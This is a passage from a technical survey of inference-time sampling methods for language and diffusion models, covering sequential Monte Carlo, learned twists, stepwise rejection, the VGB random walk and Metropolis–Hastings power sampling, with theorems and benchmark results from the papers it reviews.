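Its expected value is exactly $Z$, whatever the intermediate estimates. To see why, follow the quantity

$$M_t = \left(\prod_{s=1}^{t} \bar G_s\right) \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{h(x_{1:t}^i)}{\hat h(x_{1:t}^i)},$$

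where the sum runs over the particles after resampling. At the start, $M_0 = Z$. At the end $\hat h = h = w$, so $M_T = \hat Z$. In between, resampling replaces the plain average of $h/\hat h$ by an average weighted by $G_t$, at least in expectation. Multiplying by $\bar G_t$ cancels the normalisation and leaves the plain average of $h(x_{1:t}^i)/\hat h(x_{1:t-1}^i)$. By the recursion for $h$, the expected value of the numerator over the new token is $h(x_{1:t-1}^i)$. So $M_t$ has expected value $M_{t-1}$ at every step. The argument requires only that $\hat h$ be positive wherever $h$ is.

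The returned sample is still biased. Applying the same argument to a particular output $x$ shows that the average of $\hat Z$, counting only runs that return $x$, is $p(x)w(x)$. Therefore

$$P_N(x) = \frac{p(x)\,w(x)}{\mathbb{E}[\hat Z \mid x \text{ returned}]}.$$

This would be the target if the denominator were $Z$ for every output, but runs that find a good answer tend to have a high $\hat Z$, so the sampler returns good answers too rarely. In the four-particle example, $\hat Z$ averages 7.7 in runs that return the third answer and 1.24 in runs that return the first, while $Z$ is 2.11. For bounded incremental weights and a fixed length, the bias shrinks in proportion to $1/N$.

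An unbiased estimate can also be useless in practice. Suppose $\hat h(b)$ were 0.1 instead of the correct 12.11. A batch with one *b* and three *a*'s would then lose *b* at the first resampling 88% of the time, compared with 0.2% for the correct value. A surviving copy would receive a final weight of 74 or 546. The average of $\hat Z$ would still be 2.11, but many runs would give low values and a few would give very high ones. *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) proves that its estimate of a rare event's probability is also unbiased for any steering reward, but warns that a bad choice of reward can require an impractical number of samples.

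In some applications this kind of estimate is the main goal. In *ATLAS*, Cheng, Blessing and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion sampler for glassy materials. They used sequential Monte Carlo to follow a particle's rare escape from the cage formed by its neighbours and to estimate how the free energy changes during the escape. They compared the resulting curve with one from a conventional simulation.

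### Proposals and resampling times

The new tokens don't have to come from the base model. If the sampler draws them from another distribution $q$, called the proposal, the incremental weight becomes

$$G_t = \frac{p(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1})}{q(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1})} \cdot \frac{\hat h(x_{1:t})}{\hat h(x_{1:t-1})}.$$

Zhao and colleagues, who call $\hat h$ a twist, show that the variance of this weight is smallest for the twist-induced proposal, in which $q$ is proportional to $p(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1})\,\hat h(x_{1:t})$. The weight is then

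$$G_t = \frac{\sum_{x_t} p(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1})\,\hat h(x_{1:t})}{\hat h(x_{1:t-1})},$$

which doesn't depend on the token that the sampler draws. If $\hat h$ is exact, the recursion makes the numerator equal to the denominator, up to a constant common to all particles. All the weights are then equal and a single particle is an exact sample. The base-model proposal lacks this property, which is why the four-particle example missed its target despite the exact $h$.

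The twist-induced proposal requires $\hat h$ for every candidate token, so Zhao and colleagues use a network that outputs all these values in one pass. The true weight usually comes from a separate reward model that can't do this, so they sample the last token from an approximate proposal and correct for the approximation in the final weight.

Resampling adds noise. Even when all weights are equal, drawing $N$ particles at random with replacement drops about 37% of them. Many samplers therefore resample only when the effective sample size falls below some fraction of $N$, and multiply the incremental weights between resampling steps. Systematic resampling also reduces the noise by using one random number for the whole batch. The number of copies of a particle with share $W_i$ is then $NW_i$ rounded up or down to a whole number, so equal weights leave the batch unchanged.

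### Learning twists for language models

Lew and colleagues had already applied sequential Monte Carlo to language models in 2023, with weights that look at most a few tokens ahead. Zhao and colleagues trained twists that take account of the finished text. Their own method, contrastive twist learning, minimises the KL divergence from the true distribution of partial texts under $p^*$ to the twisted distribution $\hat p_t$, which is proportional to $p(x_{1:t})\,\hat h_\theta(x_{1:t})$. Training follows the direction

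$$\mathbb{E}_{p^*}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \hat h_\theta(x_{1:t})\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat p_t}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \hat h_\theta(x_{1:t})\right].$$

The first term raises the twist on openings of texts sampled from the target, and the second lowers it on openings to which the current twist gives high weight. The target samples come from rejection sampling if compute allows, and otherwise from sequential Monte Carlo with the current twist.

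They compared it with three older methods. A reinforcement-learning loss penalises violations of the recursion for $\log h$. SIXO trains a classifier to distinguish the openings of target texts from those of base-model texts, since the log-odds of an ideal classifier equal $\log h$ up to a constant. FUDGE trains a classifier to predict from a partial text whether the finished text will meet the condition.

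In the sentiment task, GPT2-Medium continued the prompt "I bought this", and the weight was a classifier's probability that the text was a one-star review. In the infilling task, a small story model generated 15 tokens to lead into a given 10-token continuation. Exact samples are easy to get for this task, because if the base model generates 25 tokens, the first 15 are an exact sample from the target that has the last 10 as its given continuation. The table gives KL divergences between the target and the distribution $q$ of a single sample from the twist-induced proposal, before any correction by weights. The last two rows show methods that fine-tune a model to approximate the target directly.

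| Method | Sentiment, $q$ from $p^*$ | Sentiment, $p^*$ from $q$ | Infilling, $q$ from $p^*$ | Infilling, $p^*$ from $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 0.55 | 0.47 | 23.9 | 8.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.94 | 0.81 | 31.4 | 15.0 |
| SIXO | 0.73 | 0.59 | 20.3 | 7.4 |
| FUDGE | 1.01 | 0.77 | 60.9 | 19.9 |
| Distributional policy gradient | 0.72 | 0.57 | 13.3 | 4.9 |
| PPO | 1.04 | 0.87 | 19.4 | 14.1 |

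By a theorem of Chatterjee and Diaconis, importance weighting needs roughly $\exp(D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^* \,\|\, q))$ draws to correct a proposal $q$. With the learned contrastive twist, this is about 2 draws for sentiment and about 7,000 for infilling. The twist therefore nearly solves the sentiment task, but the particles still have a lot to correct in infilling.

A third task shows how much the proposal matters. The same story model had to produce stories that a classifier rated as toxic with more than 99% probability, which are so rare that rejection sampling could take hundreds of thousands of draws. Importance sampling from the base model generally found none. Drawing tokens from the base model and resampling with the learned twist came close to exact sampling once there were enough particles. Drawing tokens from the twist-induced proposal required orders of magnitude fewer particles, and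 resampling then neither helped nor hurt.

### Diffusion models

Wu, Trippe and colleagues (2023), in *Practical and Asymptotically Exact Conditional Sampling in Diffusion Models*, introduced the twisted diffusion sampler. It estimates $h$ by evaluating the weight at the predicted clean output, the same shortcut that diffusion posterior sampling uses. It also uses the gradient of this estimate to guide the proposal. For a step from $x_t$ to the less noisy $x_{t-1}$, the incremental weight is

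$$\frac{p(x_{t-1} \mid x_t)}{q(x_{t-1} \mid x_t)} \cdot \frac{\hat h_{t-1}(x_{t-1})}{\hat h_t(x_t)}.$$

Both step distributions are Gaussian, so the sampler can compute the first ratio exactly. The weights therefore correct both the error in the guidance and the error from shifting the drift over finite steps. An initial weight of $\hat h_T(x_T)$ corrects the starting noise. Under regularity conditions, the weighted particles converge to the target as their number grows, even if the shortcut is crude. In tests on image inpainting and class-conditional generation, the method improved on the uncorrected shortcut with as few as two particles.

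The sampler must add noise, because copies of a particle would otherwise follow identical paths. The estimate must also be positive, and it needs a gradient to guide the proposal. Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, avoid the need for a gradient by proposing from the base model. Their method, Feynman–Kac steering, allows any incremental weights, called potentials, that multiply to $w(x)$ over the whole run. The difference potential is $\exp((r_t - r_{t+1})/\beta)$, where $r_t$ is the reward of the predicted clean output at time $t$. The max potential uses the highest reward the particle has had so far, and the last step divides out the excess weight so that the product is still $w(x)$. A particle that reaches the maximum reward early and stays there gains no further weight from the difference potential,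 but the max potential favours it at every resampling.

All such potentials have the same limit as $N$ grows, but they behave differently with four particles. In text-to-image tests, the max potential produced images that matched their prompts better than the difference potential did, but it could leave less variety among the particles. Singhal and colleagues resampled at only five of the 100 steps, since an image changes little from one step to the next.

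Steered with four particles, Stable Diffusion 2.1 (0.8 billion parameters) scored 0.629 on GenEval, a test of whether images match their prompts. SDXL (2.6 billion parameters) scored 0.557 without steering. Most of the gain came from having four images to choose from, since best-of-4 with the smaller model scored 0.617. For text diffusion models, steering helped about as much as doubling the number of draws. On SSD-LM, steering with four particles cut perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts a text, from 23.2 to 11.0, compared with 13.6 for best-of-4 and 11.2 for best-of-8.

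Resampling helped far more when the desired output was rare. A second text model, MDLM, produced toxic text 0.3% of the time, and steering with eight particles raised this to 64.7%. Eight independent draws would include a toxic text only 2.4% of the time, so filtering them can't do better than that. Sequential Monte Carlo can, because it concentrates computation on partial outputs that already look likely to become toxic.

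These experiments measure how high the reward goes, but not how closely the outputs follow the tilted distribution. The reported image is the particle with the highest reward. The reward ranges from $-2$ to 2 and $\beta$ was 0.1, so weights could differ by a factor of up to $e^{40}$.

### Learning a twist in small steps

For diffusion models, a twist is hard to learn when the target is far from the base model, because a few trajectories carry nearly all the weight. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) approaches the target in stages. Each round generates particles with the current twist and computes each trajectory's remaining weight, the ratio of its probability under the target to its probability under the current distribution. The method then raises these weights to a power $\tau$ between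 0 and 1, chosen so that the reweighted distribution stays within a set KL divergence of the current one, and fits the next twist by maximum likelihood to the trajectories with these milder weights. Wang and colleagues prove that this reweighting, before the fitting step, never increases the variance of the remaining weights.

On MDLM, three rounds of 16 particles reached a perplexity of 29.8, compared with 36.7 for Feynman–Kac steering with 48 particles, 44.1 for best-of-48, and 104.4 for the base model. The three-round method produced a smaller share of distinct three-word sequences than Feynman–Kac steering (0.833 versus 0.888). It scored higher on grammatical acceptability (0.727 versus 0.393), but its reward included that score and the reward for Feynman–Kac steering did not.

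Results for images are less clear. The table compares two sets of tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, both with ImageReward as the steering reward.

| Tests by | Method | Trajectories | ImageReward | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singhal and colleagues | Best-of-n | 4 | 0.737 | 0.524 |
| | Feynman–Kac steering | 4 | 0.898 | 0.546 |
| Wang and colleagues | Best-of-n | 4 | 0.750 | 0.599 |
| | Feynman–Kac steering | 4 | 0.718 | 0.553 |
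| | Best-of-n | 8 | 0.945 | 0.670 |
| | Feynman–Kac steering | 8 | 0.930 | 0.630 |
| | Trust-region twist | 2 × 4 | 0.979 | 0.601 |

Feynman–Kac steering beat best-of-4 in the first set of tests and lost to it in the second, perhaps because the potentials or other settings differed. The trust-region method achieved the highest ImageReward, but best-of-8 did better on GenEval, which neither method was optimising. The comparison also counts trajectories, so it leaves out the time spent training the twist.

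### How many particles are enough

Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, bound the number of particles for the base-model proposal. They assume that one step changes $\hat h$ by at most a factor $L$ in either direction. They also assume that, at every partial text, $\hat h$ is within a factor $1+\varepsilon$ of its own average one step later. The exact $h$ equals this average, so $\varepsilon$, called the Bellman error, measures how badly $\hat h$ violates the recursion. The total variation error is then at most $\delta$ if

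$$N \ge \frac{L^6\, T\, (1+\varepsilon)^{6(T-1)}}{2\delta}.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is of order $1/T$, the last factor in the numerator stays bounded and the number of particles grows only in proportion to $T$. If $\varepsilon$ is fixed, the bound grows exponentially. For $T = 100$, $L = 2$ and $\delta = 0.1$, it is 32,000 particles at $\varepsilon = 0$, about 12 million at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and about $10^{29}$ at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. (A step can be a whole sentence, so 100 steps may make a long text.)

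Part of this growth is unavoidable. Zhu and Lu prove that any sampler that can only draw next steps from the base model and look up $\hat h$ needs time of order $(1+\varepsilon)^{2T/3}$ in the worst case. They also bound the error of a single uncorrected particle from the twist-induced proposal by $2T\varepsilon$, which is informative only when $\varepsilon$ is below $1/(2T)$.

Their assumptions must hold for every partial text, so one bad estimate on a text that almost never occurs can ruin the bound. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, replace this worst case by an average. They assume that no single step raises the exact $h$ by more than a factor $C$. Let $p_t^*$ be the distribution of partial texts under the target, and $\hat p_t$ the approximation that uses $\hat h$ in place of $h$. Then the total variation error is at most

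$$\sqrt{\frac{C}{N}}\left(T + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\sqrt{\chi^2(p_t^* \,\|\, \hat p_t)}\right).$$

When the weights are positive, the chi-squared divergence has a simple form:

$$1 + \chi^2(p_t^* \,\|\, \hat p_t) = \mathbb{E}_{p_t^*}\left[\frac{\hat h}{h}\right] \mathbb{E}_{p_t^*}\left[\frac{h}{\hat h}\right].$$

Suppose $\hat h$ is 100 times too low on partial texts that make up 0.1% of the target, and correct elsewhere. The worst-case error is a factor of 100, but the chi-squared divergence is only 0.1.

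The new bound can be larger than Zhu and Lu's. For $T = 100$, $C = 2$, exact estimates and a 10% error, it requires 2 million particles, compared with their 32,000. But it grows slowly with the chi-squared divergence, reaching only about 8 million when the divergence is 1 at every step. The condition on $C$ can also be hard to satisfy for language models, because $h$ jumps when a crucial token that the base model rarely chooses appears.

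Golowich and colleagues prove that even with exact estimates, the base-model proposal can need on the order of $\sqrt{T}$ particles for a text of $T$ steps, although one particle from the twist-induced proposal would be exact. To avoid this, they replace resampling with a rejection test on each new step, and the error falls to zero as the estimates become exact. They also prove that if $\hat h$ is wrong by constant factors, any method that never looks ahead needs more than $\log T/(4\log\log T)$ particles for sufficiently long texts. This bound is below 2 even for a million steps, so it matters only in the limit of very long texts.

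Another addition is to accept a finished run with probability proportional to $\hat Z$, capped at 1, and otherwise start again. Without the cap, this would remove the bias exactly, because the average of $\hat Z$ over all runs, counting those that don't return $x$ as zero, is $p(x)w(x)$. If $\hat h$ is within a constant factor of $h$ everywhere, the remaining error falls exponentially with $N$.

Golowich and colleagues tested the theory on a task where they could compute $h$ exactly and then distort it to get $\hat h$. The base distribution was the output distribution of the small language model Qwen3-0.6B for one prompt, and the target was its output distribution for another. With 32 particles, sampling error rose as $\hat h$ became less accurate. In a separate test, it rose with the average distance between the two next-token distributions, a stand-in for $C$.

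The results differed on mathematics problems, where $\hat h$ came from a process reward model, a network that scores partial solutions. With 32 particles, sequential Monte Carlo was at least as accurate as best-of-32 on the vast majority of the MATH500 problems. But when Golowich and colleagues sharpened the scores on ten of the problems, the chi-squared divergence often rose along with accuracy. They suspect that sharper scores remove more of the wrong partial solutions but also some of the correct ones. A distribution that covers only some of the correct solutions approximates the target poorly but still gives correct answers.

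### Shared ancestors and early mistakes

Every resampling leaves some particles without descendants, so after enough rounds all the survivors descend from one earlier particle. With equal weights and random draws, this takes about $2N$ rounds on average, or about 60 for 32 particles. Unequal weights usually shorten this. The final texts then share an opening, and any error in it affects all of them.

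*Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) measured the loss of variety by counting distinct four-token sequences. Settings that resampled more readily gave higher rewards but less variety. The paper therefore counts a whole run of $N$ particles as one usable sample. A developer who wants ten independent outputs would need ten runs.

Early resampling is especially harmful when the scores are overconfident. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (Giannone, Xu et al., 2025) compared a process reward model's scores for the first 1,000 tokens of a solution with how often the base model then finished it correctly. The scores were consistently too high. They also varied more between solutions than the little information available at that stage justified, so resampling filled most of the batch with copies of a few particles.

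Another problem with the standard filter in their tests is that it weights each particle by $\exp(r_t)$ at every step, where $r_t$ is the current score, instead of by the ratio of successive estimates, so the weights don't cancel. If two solutions keep scores of 0.8 and 0.4 for ten steps, the ratio form gives the first $e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$ times the total weight of the second, while the filter gives it $e^{4} \approx 55$ times.

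Giannone and colleagues flatten the resampling weights during the first half of generation whenever the effective sample size falls to half of $N$ or below. With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, this raised accuracy from 60.2% to 66.4% on MATH500 and from 22.7% to 25.0% on the harder DeepMath set. With the 7-billion-parameter version, accuracy on MATH500 rose from 70.3% to 71.1%. Each test used 128 problems, so the largest gain is eight problems and the smallest is one. In a second change, the sampler looks one step ahead by provisionally extending each particle, multiplying its weight by the score of the extension, and discarding the extension before continuing.

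## Rejecting or undoing individual steps

Particle methods correct a poor estimate of $h$ by comparing many partial outputs. A sampler that works on a single output can instead correct it by rejecting a proposed step, deleting steps it has already taken, or regenerating the end of a finished text.

### Rejection at every step

Suppose that the reward divided by $\beta$ always lies between $-B$ and $B$. The h-function then lies between $e^{-B}$ and $e^B$, and we can clip any estimate $\hat h$ to the same range. The sampler draws a next step from the base model, accepts it with probability

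$$\frac{\hat h(\text{next})}{e^B} = \exp(\hat V(\text{next}) - B), \qquad \hat V = \log \hat h,$$

and draws again until it accepts. A diffusion sampler applies the same test to its starting noise. As with rejection of whole outputs, the accepted steps follow the base probabilities multiplied by $\hat h(\text{next})$, so with the exact $h$ the finished outputs follow $p^*$. Unlike the twist-induced proposal, this method doesn't need $\hat h$ for every possible next step. It therefore also works in continuous spaces.

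With the exact $h$, each step takes $e^B/h(\text{current})$ proposals on average, which can be as high as $e^{2B}$. For the three answers at $\beta = 0.5$, subtracting 1 from every reward gives $B = 2$ without changing the target. The sampler then needs about 26 proposals for the first token and, if that token is *b*, another 4.5 for the second. Rejecting whole answers also took 26 draws, so checking each step saves almost nothing in this example.

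The waste comes from a bound that is looser than necessary. In the original units, $e^B$ corresponds to 54.6, the largest weight of a finished answer, but no first token has an $h$ above 12.11. Accepting the first token with probability $h/12.11$ gives the same distribution after only 5.7 proposals on average.

### Learned bounds

Madhow and colleagues train a bound that depends on the current partial output. They call it a Learnable Chernoff Baseline. The sampler accepts a step with probability

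$$\min\left\{1,\ \exp\left(\hat V(\text{next}) - b(\text{current}) - \tau\right)\right\},$$

where $b$ is a learned function and $\tau$ is a safety margin. As in rejection of whole outputs, a bound that is too low has the effect of clipping the value. The user sets a parameter $\delta$, the largest acceptable probability that a proposal exceeds the bound, and the Chernoff inequality gives a sufficient margin:

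$$\tau = \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(\log\frac{1}{\delta} + \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda(\hat V(\text{next}) - b(\text{current}))}\right]\right).$$

Training sets $b$ and $\lambda$ to minimise a bound on the sampling error. A smaller $\delta$ makes the sampler more accurate but increases the number of proposals.

The guarantee is simplest when $\hat V(\text{next})$ is sub-Gaussian given the current state, which means that its tails fall at least as fast as those of a Gaussian with some standard deviation $\sigma_t$. The total variation distance from the sampler with exact stepwise rejection is then at most

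$$\frac{2\delta}{(1-c)^2} \sum_t \exp\left(2\sigma_t\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)} + 2\epsilon_0\right).$$

Here $c$ is the largest probability, over all states, that a proposal reaches the bound, and $\epsilon_0$ is the error from fitting the bound on limited data. The formula assumes that $\delta$ is at most $e^{-2\sigma_t^2}$ and doesn't contain the output dimension. For 100 steps with $\sigma_t = 0.1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the error is at most 0.5% and each step takes at most 2.6 proposals on average, if $c$ and $\epsilon_0$ are negligible. For diffusion models of Gaussian mixtures with a smooth reward, Madhow and colleagues prove that $\sigma_t$ shrinks as the noise in each step shrinks.

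This bound leaves out the error in $\hat V$. A separate bound limits that error's contribution to $e^{2B}/2$ times the square root of the summed mean squared errors in $\hat V$. With $B = 2$ and a typical error of 0.01 at each of 100 steps, this limit is 2.7, which is useless because total variation distance never exceeds 1.

In a two-dimensional test, the base model put 5% of its probability in a Gaussian mode on the left and 95% in one on the right. The reward was 1 in a region at the far left with base probability of about 0.001. Exact stepwise rejection took 69 times as much computation as an unguided sample, while rejection with the learned bounds took 5.5 times as much and needed about a seventh as many queries as best-of-n for a comparable reward. Its samples closely matched those from exact stepwise rejection, but neither method matched $p^*$ because of errors in $\hat V$. Running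 the sampler three times and keeping the best output brought the distribution close to $p^*$.

Madhow and colleagues also tested LLaDA, a masked diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters. They prompted it to write a three-sentence story whose sentences began with A, B and C, and the reward was a third of a point for each correct letter.

| Method | $\beta$ | Mean reward | Computation relative to one sample |
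|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | – | 0.766 | 1.00 |
| Best-of-2 | – | 0.893 | 2.00 |
| Stepwise rejection | 0.3 | 0.863 | 1.98 |
| Learned bounds | 0.3 | 0.885 | 1.21 |
| Stepwise rejection | 0.1 | 0.923 | 12.60 |
| Learned bounds | 0.1 | 0.917 | 1.59 |

The learned bounds matched best-of-2 with 20–40% fewer queries. These runs used $\delta = 0.5$, at which the error bound is above 1, so the theory doesn't guarantee that the outputs follow the intended distribution.

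### How small errors compound

Rejection makes each step follow $\hat h$ faithfully, including its mistakes. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how these mistakes build up over a long text. In its example, the base model writes $T$ letters, each *a*, *b* or *c* with equal probability, and the target forbids *c*. The exact $h$ of a permitted opening of $t$ letters is $(2/3)^{T-t}$. If the estimate is 10% too high whenever the last letter is *a*, the stepwise sampler chooses *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%.

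The total variation error is 2% for a single letter, about 19% for 100 letters, 55% for 1,000 and 98% for 10,000. The expected number of *a*'s is too high by an amount proportional to $T$, while the standard deviation of the count grows only like $\sqrt{T}$, so the excess becomes obvious in a long text.

In their second example, the estimate $\hat h$ is correct but one step late. The base model generates random bits, and the weight is $e$ raised to the number of ones, so the target has ones in 73% of positions on average. Because $\hat h$ ignores the newest bit, it gives both candidates for that bit the same value, and the stepwise sampler produces 50% ones, like the base model. The estimate does show whether the previous bit was a good choice, but a sampler that only moves forward can't go back and change it.

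Rohatgi and colleagues prove that errors don't compound if $\hat h$ is the exact h-function of some slightly different weight, since the stepwise sampler then samples exactly from a slightly wrong target. A network that learns $h$ by regression generally isn't the exact h-function of any weight, because nothing forces its values at successive steps to satisfy the recursion.

### A random walk that can delete tokens

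Rohatgi and colleagues' remedy, VGB, lets the sampler move backwards. Its state is a partial text $x_{1:t}$. At each move it stays put with probability 1/2. Otherwise it either appends a token or deletes the last one, with probabilities proportional to

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t})\,\hat h(x_{1:t+1}) \ \text{ for appending } x_{t+1}, \qquad \hat h(x_{1:t}) \ \text{ for deleting } x_t.$$

The empty text allows no deletion, and a finished text allows nothing else.

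We can find the walk's long-run distribution by assigning the number $p(x_{1:t+1})\,\hat h(x_{1:t+1})$ to the connection between each pair of neighbouring texts $x_{1:t}$ and $x_{1:t+1}$. This number equals the base probability of either text times its weight for moving to the other. So if each text's long-run probability is proportional to the sum of the numbers on its connections, the walk makes each move as often as its reverse. A finished text has only one connection, where the sampler uses the true weight $w(x)$, so its long-run probability is proportional to $p(x)w(x)$. The finished texts therefore have exactly the target's relative probabilities, whatever the errors in $\hat h$ at partial texts.

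Errors in $\hat h$ still affect how quickly the walk approaches its long-run distribution. In the two-token tree, suppose again that $\hat h(b)$ is 0.1 instead of 12.11. When the walk leaves the empty text, it moves to *b* only 1.1% of the time, compared with 57% for the correct value. In the long run it still visits the three finished answers in the ratio 0.426 to 0.315 to 0.259, because once it reaches *b*, it goes back and forth between *b* and the two answers below it many times before leaving.

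VGB generalises a random walk that Sinclair and Jerrum published in 1989 for a uniform base distribution and weights of 0 or 1. In that case $h$ is the fraction of completions that satisfy the constraint. Sinclair and Jerrum used the walk to show that a program that counts solutions approximately can also be used to sample them almost uniformly.

The main theorem assumes that $\hat h$ is within a factor $1+\varepsilon$ of $h$ at every partial text and that the weights of finished texts are exact. To bring the error of the finished texts below $\delta$, the walk needs on the order of

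$$T^2\,(1+\varepsilon)^4 \log(1/\delta)$$

moves, up to logarithmic factors. The factor $T^2$ is natural, because with the exact $h$ the walk is equally likely to lengthen or shorten a partial text, and such a walk needs about $T^2$ moves to cover a distance of $T$. At the end, it is at a finished text with probability at least $1/(8(1+\varepsilon)T)$, so it may need about $T$ attempts, for a total time of order $T^3$. Making the walk linger at finished texts reduces this to $T^2$. The important difference from stepwise sampling is that $\varepsilon$ can stay fixed as texts get longer.

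An estimate trained on data rarely satisfies a condition on every partial text. A second theorem requires only that the averages of $\hat h/h$ and $h/\hat h$ over the target's partial texts be at most $1+\varepsilon$, but its conclusion is much weaker. After on the order of $T^5(1+\varepsilon)^6/\delta^4$ moves, all but a fraction $\delta$ of the target's outputs have at least $\delta/(48T(1+\varepsilon)^2)$ times their correct probability. For $T = 100$, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, an output could still have only 1/192,000 of its correct probability. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that some more familiar conditions, such as a small mean squared error in $\log \hat h$, are not enough for any efficient algorithm.

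Golowich and colleagues note that their guarantee for particle methods is stronger under such average conditions. Particles can also run in parallel and finish in time proportional to $T$, while VGB must make its moves one after another.

Rohatgi and colleagues compared VGB with stepwise sampling in several small experiments. With a trained $\hat h$ on the three-letter task, VGB had a lower KL divergence from the target, and its advantage grew with length. They also used the language model Qwen-2.5-0.5B to write test cases for a Python function. VGB matched the target's distribution of test-case lengths better, with an error of 69.8, compared with 92.2 for stepwise sampling. The differences in the types of objects in the tests and the share of distinct tests were within the noise.

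Another task was to write 32 tokens of English without the letter "e". Here $\hat h$ was zero once the text contained an "e", and otherwise a constant raised to the number of tokens left. Stepwise sampling with this estimate only blocks each "e" as it comes up, which is the error described earlier for hard constraints. VGB can undo an opening that makes the letter hard to avoid. GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's sentences more coherent than those from stepwise sampling over a wide range of constants.

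The experiments stop the walk at the first finished text, which saves time but loses the guarantee. In the tree with $\hat h(b) = 0.1$, this shortcut would return the first answer about 99% of the time instead of 43%.

*VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) extends the walk to partly masked sequences, and *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) shows that VGB is a special case of a Markov chain with rewinding.

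### Revising a finished text

Metropolis–Hastings sampling needs no estimate of $h$. It starts with a complete text, proposes a changed version, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that leaves the target distribution unchanged. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, apply it to language models under the name QAlign, using a proposal from an earlier machine-translation method. The sampler chooses a position in the current text $x$ uniformly at random, keeps everything before it, and lets the base model write a new ending. It accepts the new text $x'$ with probability

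$$\min\left\{1,\ \exp\left(\frac{r(x') - r(x)}{\beta}\right)\frac{|x|}{|x'|}\right\},$$

where $|x|$ is the number of tokens. If it rejects the proposal, the old text counts again as the next sample.

The general rule multiplies the ratio of target probabilities by the ratio of the reverse and forward proposal probabilities. The sampler draws the new ending from the base model, whose probabilities also appear as factors in the target, so these factors cancel, and so does $Z$. The length ratio remains because any given position is less likely to be chosen in a longer text. The sampler therefore needs only generated text and rewards, which a paid API can provide.

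The samples converge to $p^*$, but the theory does not rule out very slow convergence. If every proposal for the three answers restarted from the first token, the total variation error after $n$ steps would be at most $(1 - 1/26)^n$, so the method would be no faster than rejection sampling of whole answers. Keeping part of a good text can make it faster, but also makes successive samples similar, which Faria and Smith acknowledge limits how quickly the chain explores.

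They chose $\beta$ to give an acceptance rate of about 50% on 128 training samples, so that the chain would keep moving. They therefore set the target to suit the sampler rather than to get the desired balance between reward and base model.

In the main test, each method generated 1,024 texts per problem with the model Tülu3-8B-SFT. QAlign took a majority vote over its texts or, for open-ended tasks, chose the text most similar to the others. Its average score on five benchmarks was 67.1%. Weighted voting, which targets the same distribution by applying importance weights to independent samples, scored 59.2%, and best-of-n scored 53.5%. About two-thirds of the gap between QAlign and weighted voting comes from one benchmark, IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. On the other four, the average gap is 3.3 points.

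### Using the model's own likelihood as the reward

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) targets a distribution proportional to $p(x)^\alpha$ with $\alpha = 4$, so the reward is a multiple of $\log p(x)$ and no separate reward function is needed. The idea is that a model's most probable solutions are more often correct than its other solutions.

The power target differs from a low temperature setting, which sharpens the distribution one token at a time. Suppose the first token *a* leads to one text with probability 0.4, and *b* leads to two texts with probability 0.3 each. The power target gives *a* a probability of $0.4^4/(0.4^4 + 2 \times 0.3^4)$, or 61%. Token-by-token sharpening gives it $0.4^4/(0.4^4 + 0.6^4)$, or 16%, because it adds the probabilities of the two texts after *b* before taking the power.

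Karan and Du's sampler builds a text in blocks of 192 tokens. After each block, it makes ten Metropolis–Hastings steps. Each step picks a random position in the text so far and regenerates everything after it at a low temperature. The proposals no longer come from $p$, so the acceptance rule needs the token probabilities. A typical solution requires generating about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

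Ten steps are unlikely to revisit an important choice made early in the text. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, point out that a proof's strategy may be settled in its first few tokens. If the choice is at token 10 of 1,000, a uniformly chosen cut revisits it only 1% of the time, and the other proposals rewrite only details. Their sampler cuts more often where the entropy of the next-token distribution, a measure of the model's uncertainty, has just risen. Because the cut probabilities then depend on the text, the acceptance rule includes a correction that preserves the target distribution.

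They prove that this helps in a simplified model of reasoning, in which entropy rises only at real decisions and all lines of reasoning are about equally likely. For a text with $k$ decisions, the new sampler takes on the order of $k$ steps, while uniform cuts take at least on the order of $T/b_1$, where $b_1$ is the position of the first decision. The difference is less clear-cut in real texts. When Zhou and colleagues regenerated solutions from the positions with the largest entropy jumps, 63% of the final answers were distinct, compared with 47% for the smallest jumps.

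Other work modifies the chain. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) skips nearly deterministic blocks and tries several new endings at points of high entropy. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) adds a second chain, which moves more freely because its target is flatter, and swaps texts between the two. *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models* (2026) proves that a sampler that changes one token at a time is fast at high temperatures but can take exponentially long at low ones, which suggests that sharp targets will cause trouble.

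### Do these samplers reach the power target?

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, conclude that they don't at realistic budgets. They ran 400 Metropolis–Hastings steps and found that, as $\alpha$ increased, the chains got stuck and nearly all the proposals they accepted raised the likelihood. The sampler behaved like a local search for the most probable text.

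The table collects accuracies from three papers for the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the mathematics benchmark MATH500.

| Method | Karan and Du | Zhou and colleagues | Talwar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.8% | 35.9% | 39.0% |
| Token-by-token sharpening | 62.8% | 62.3% | 63.1% |
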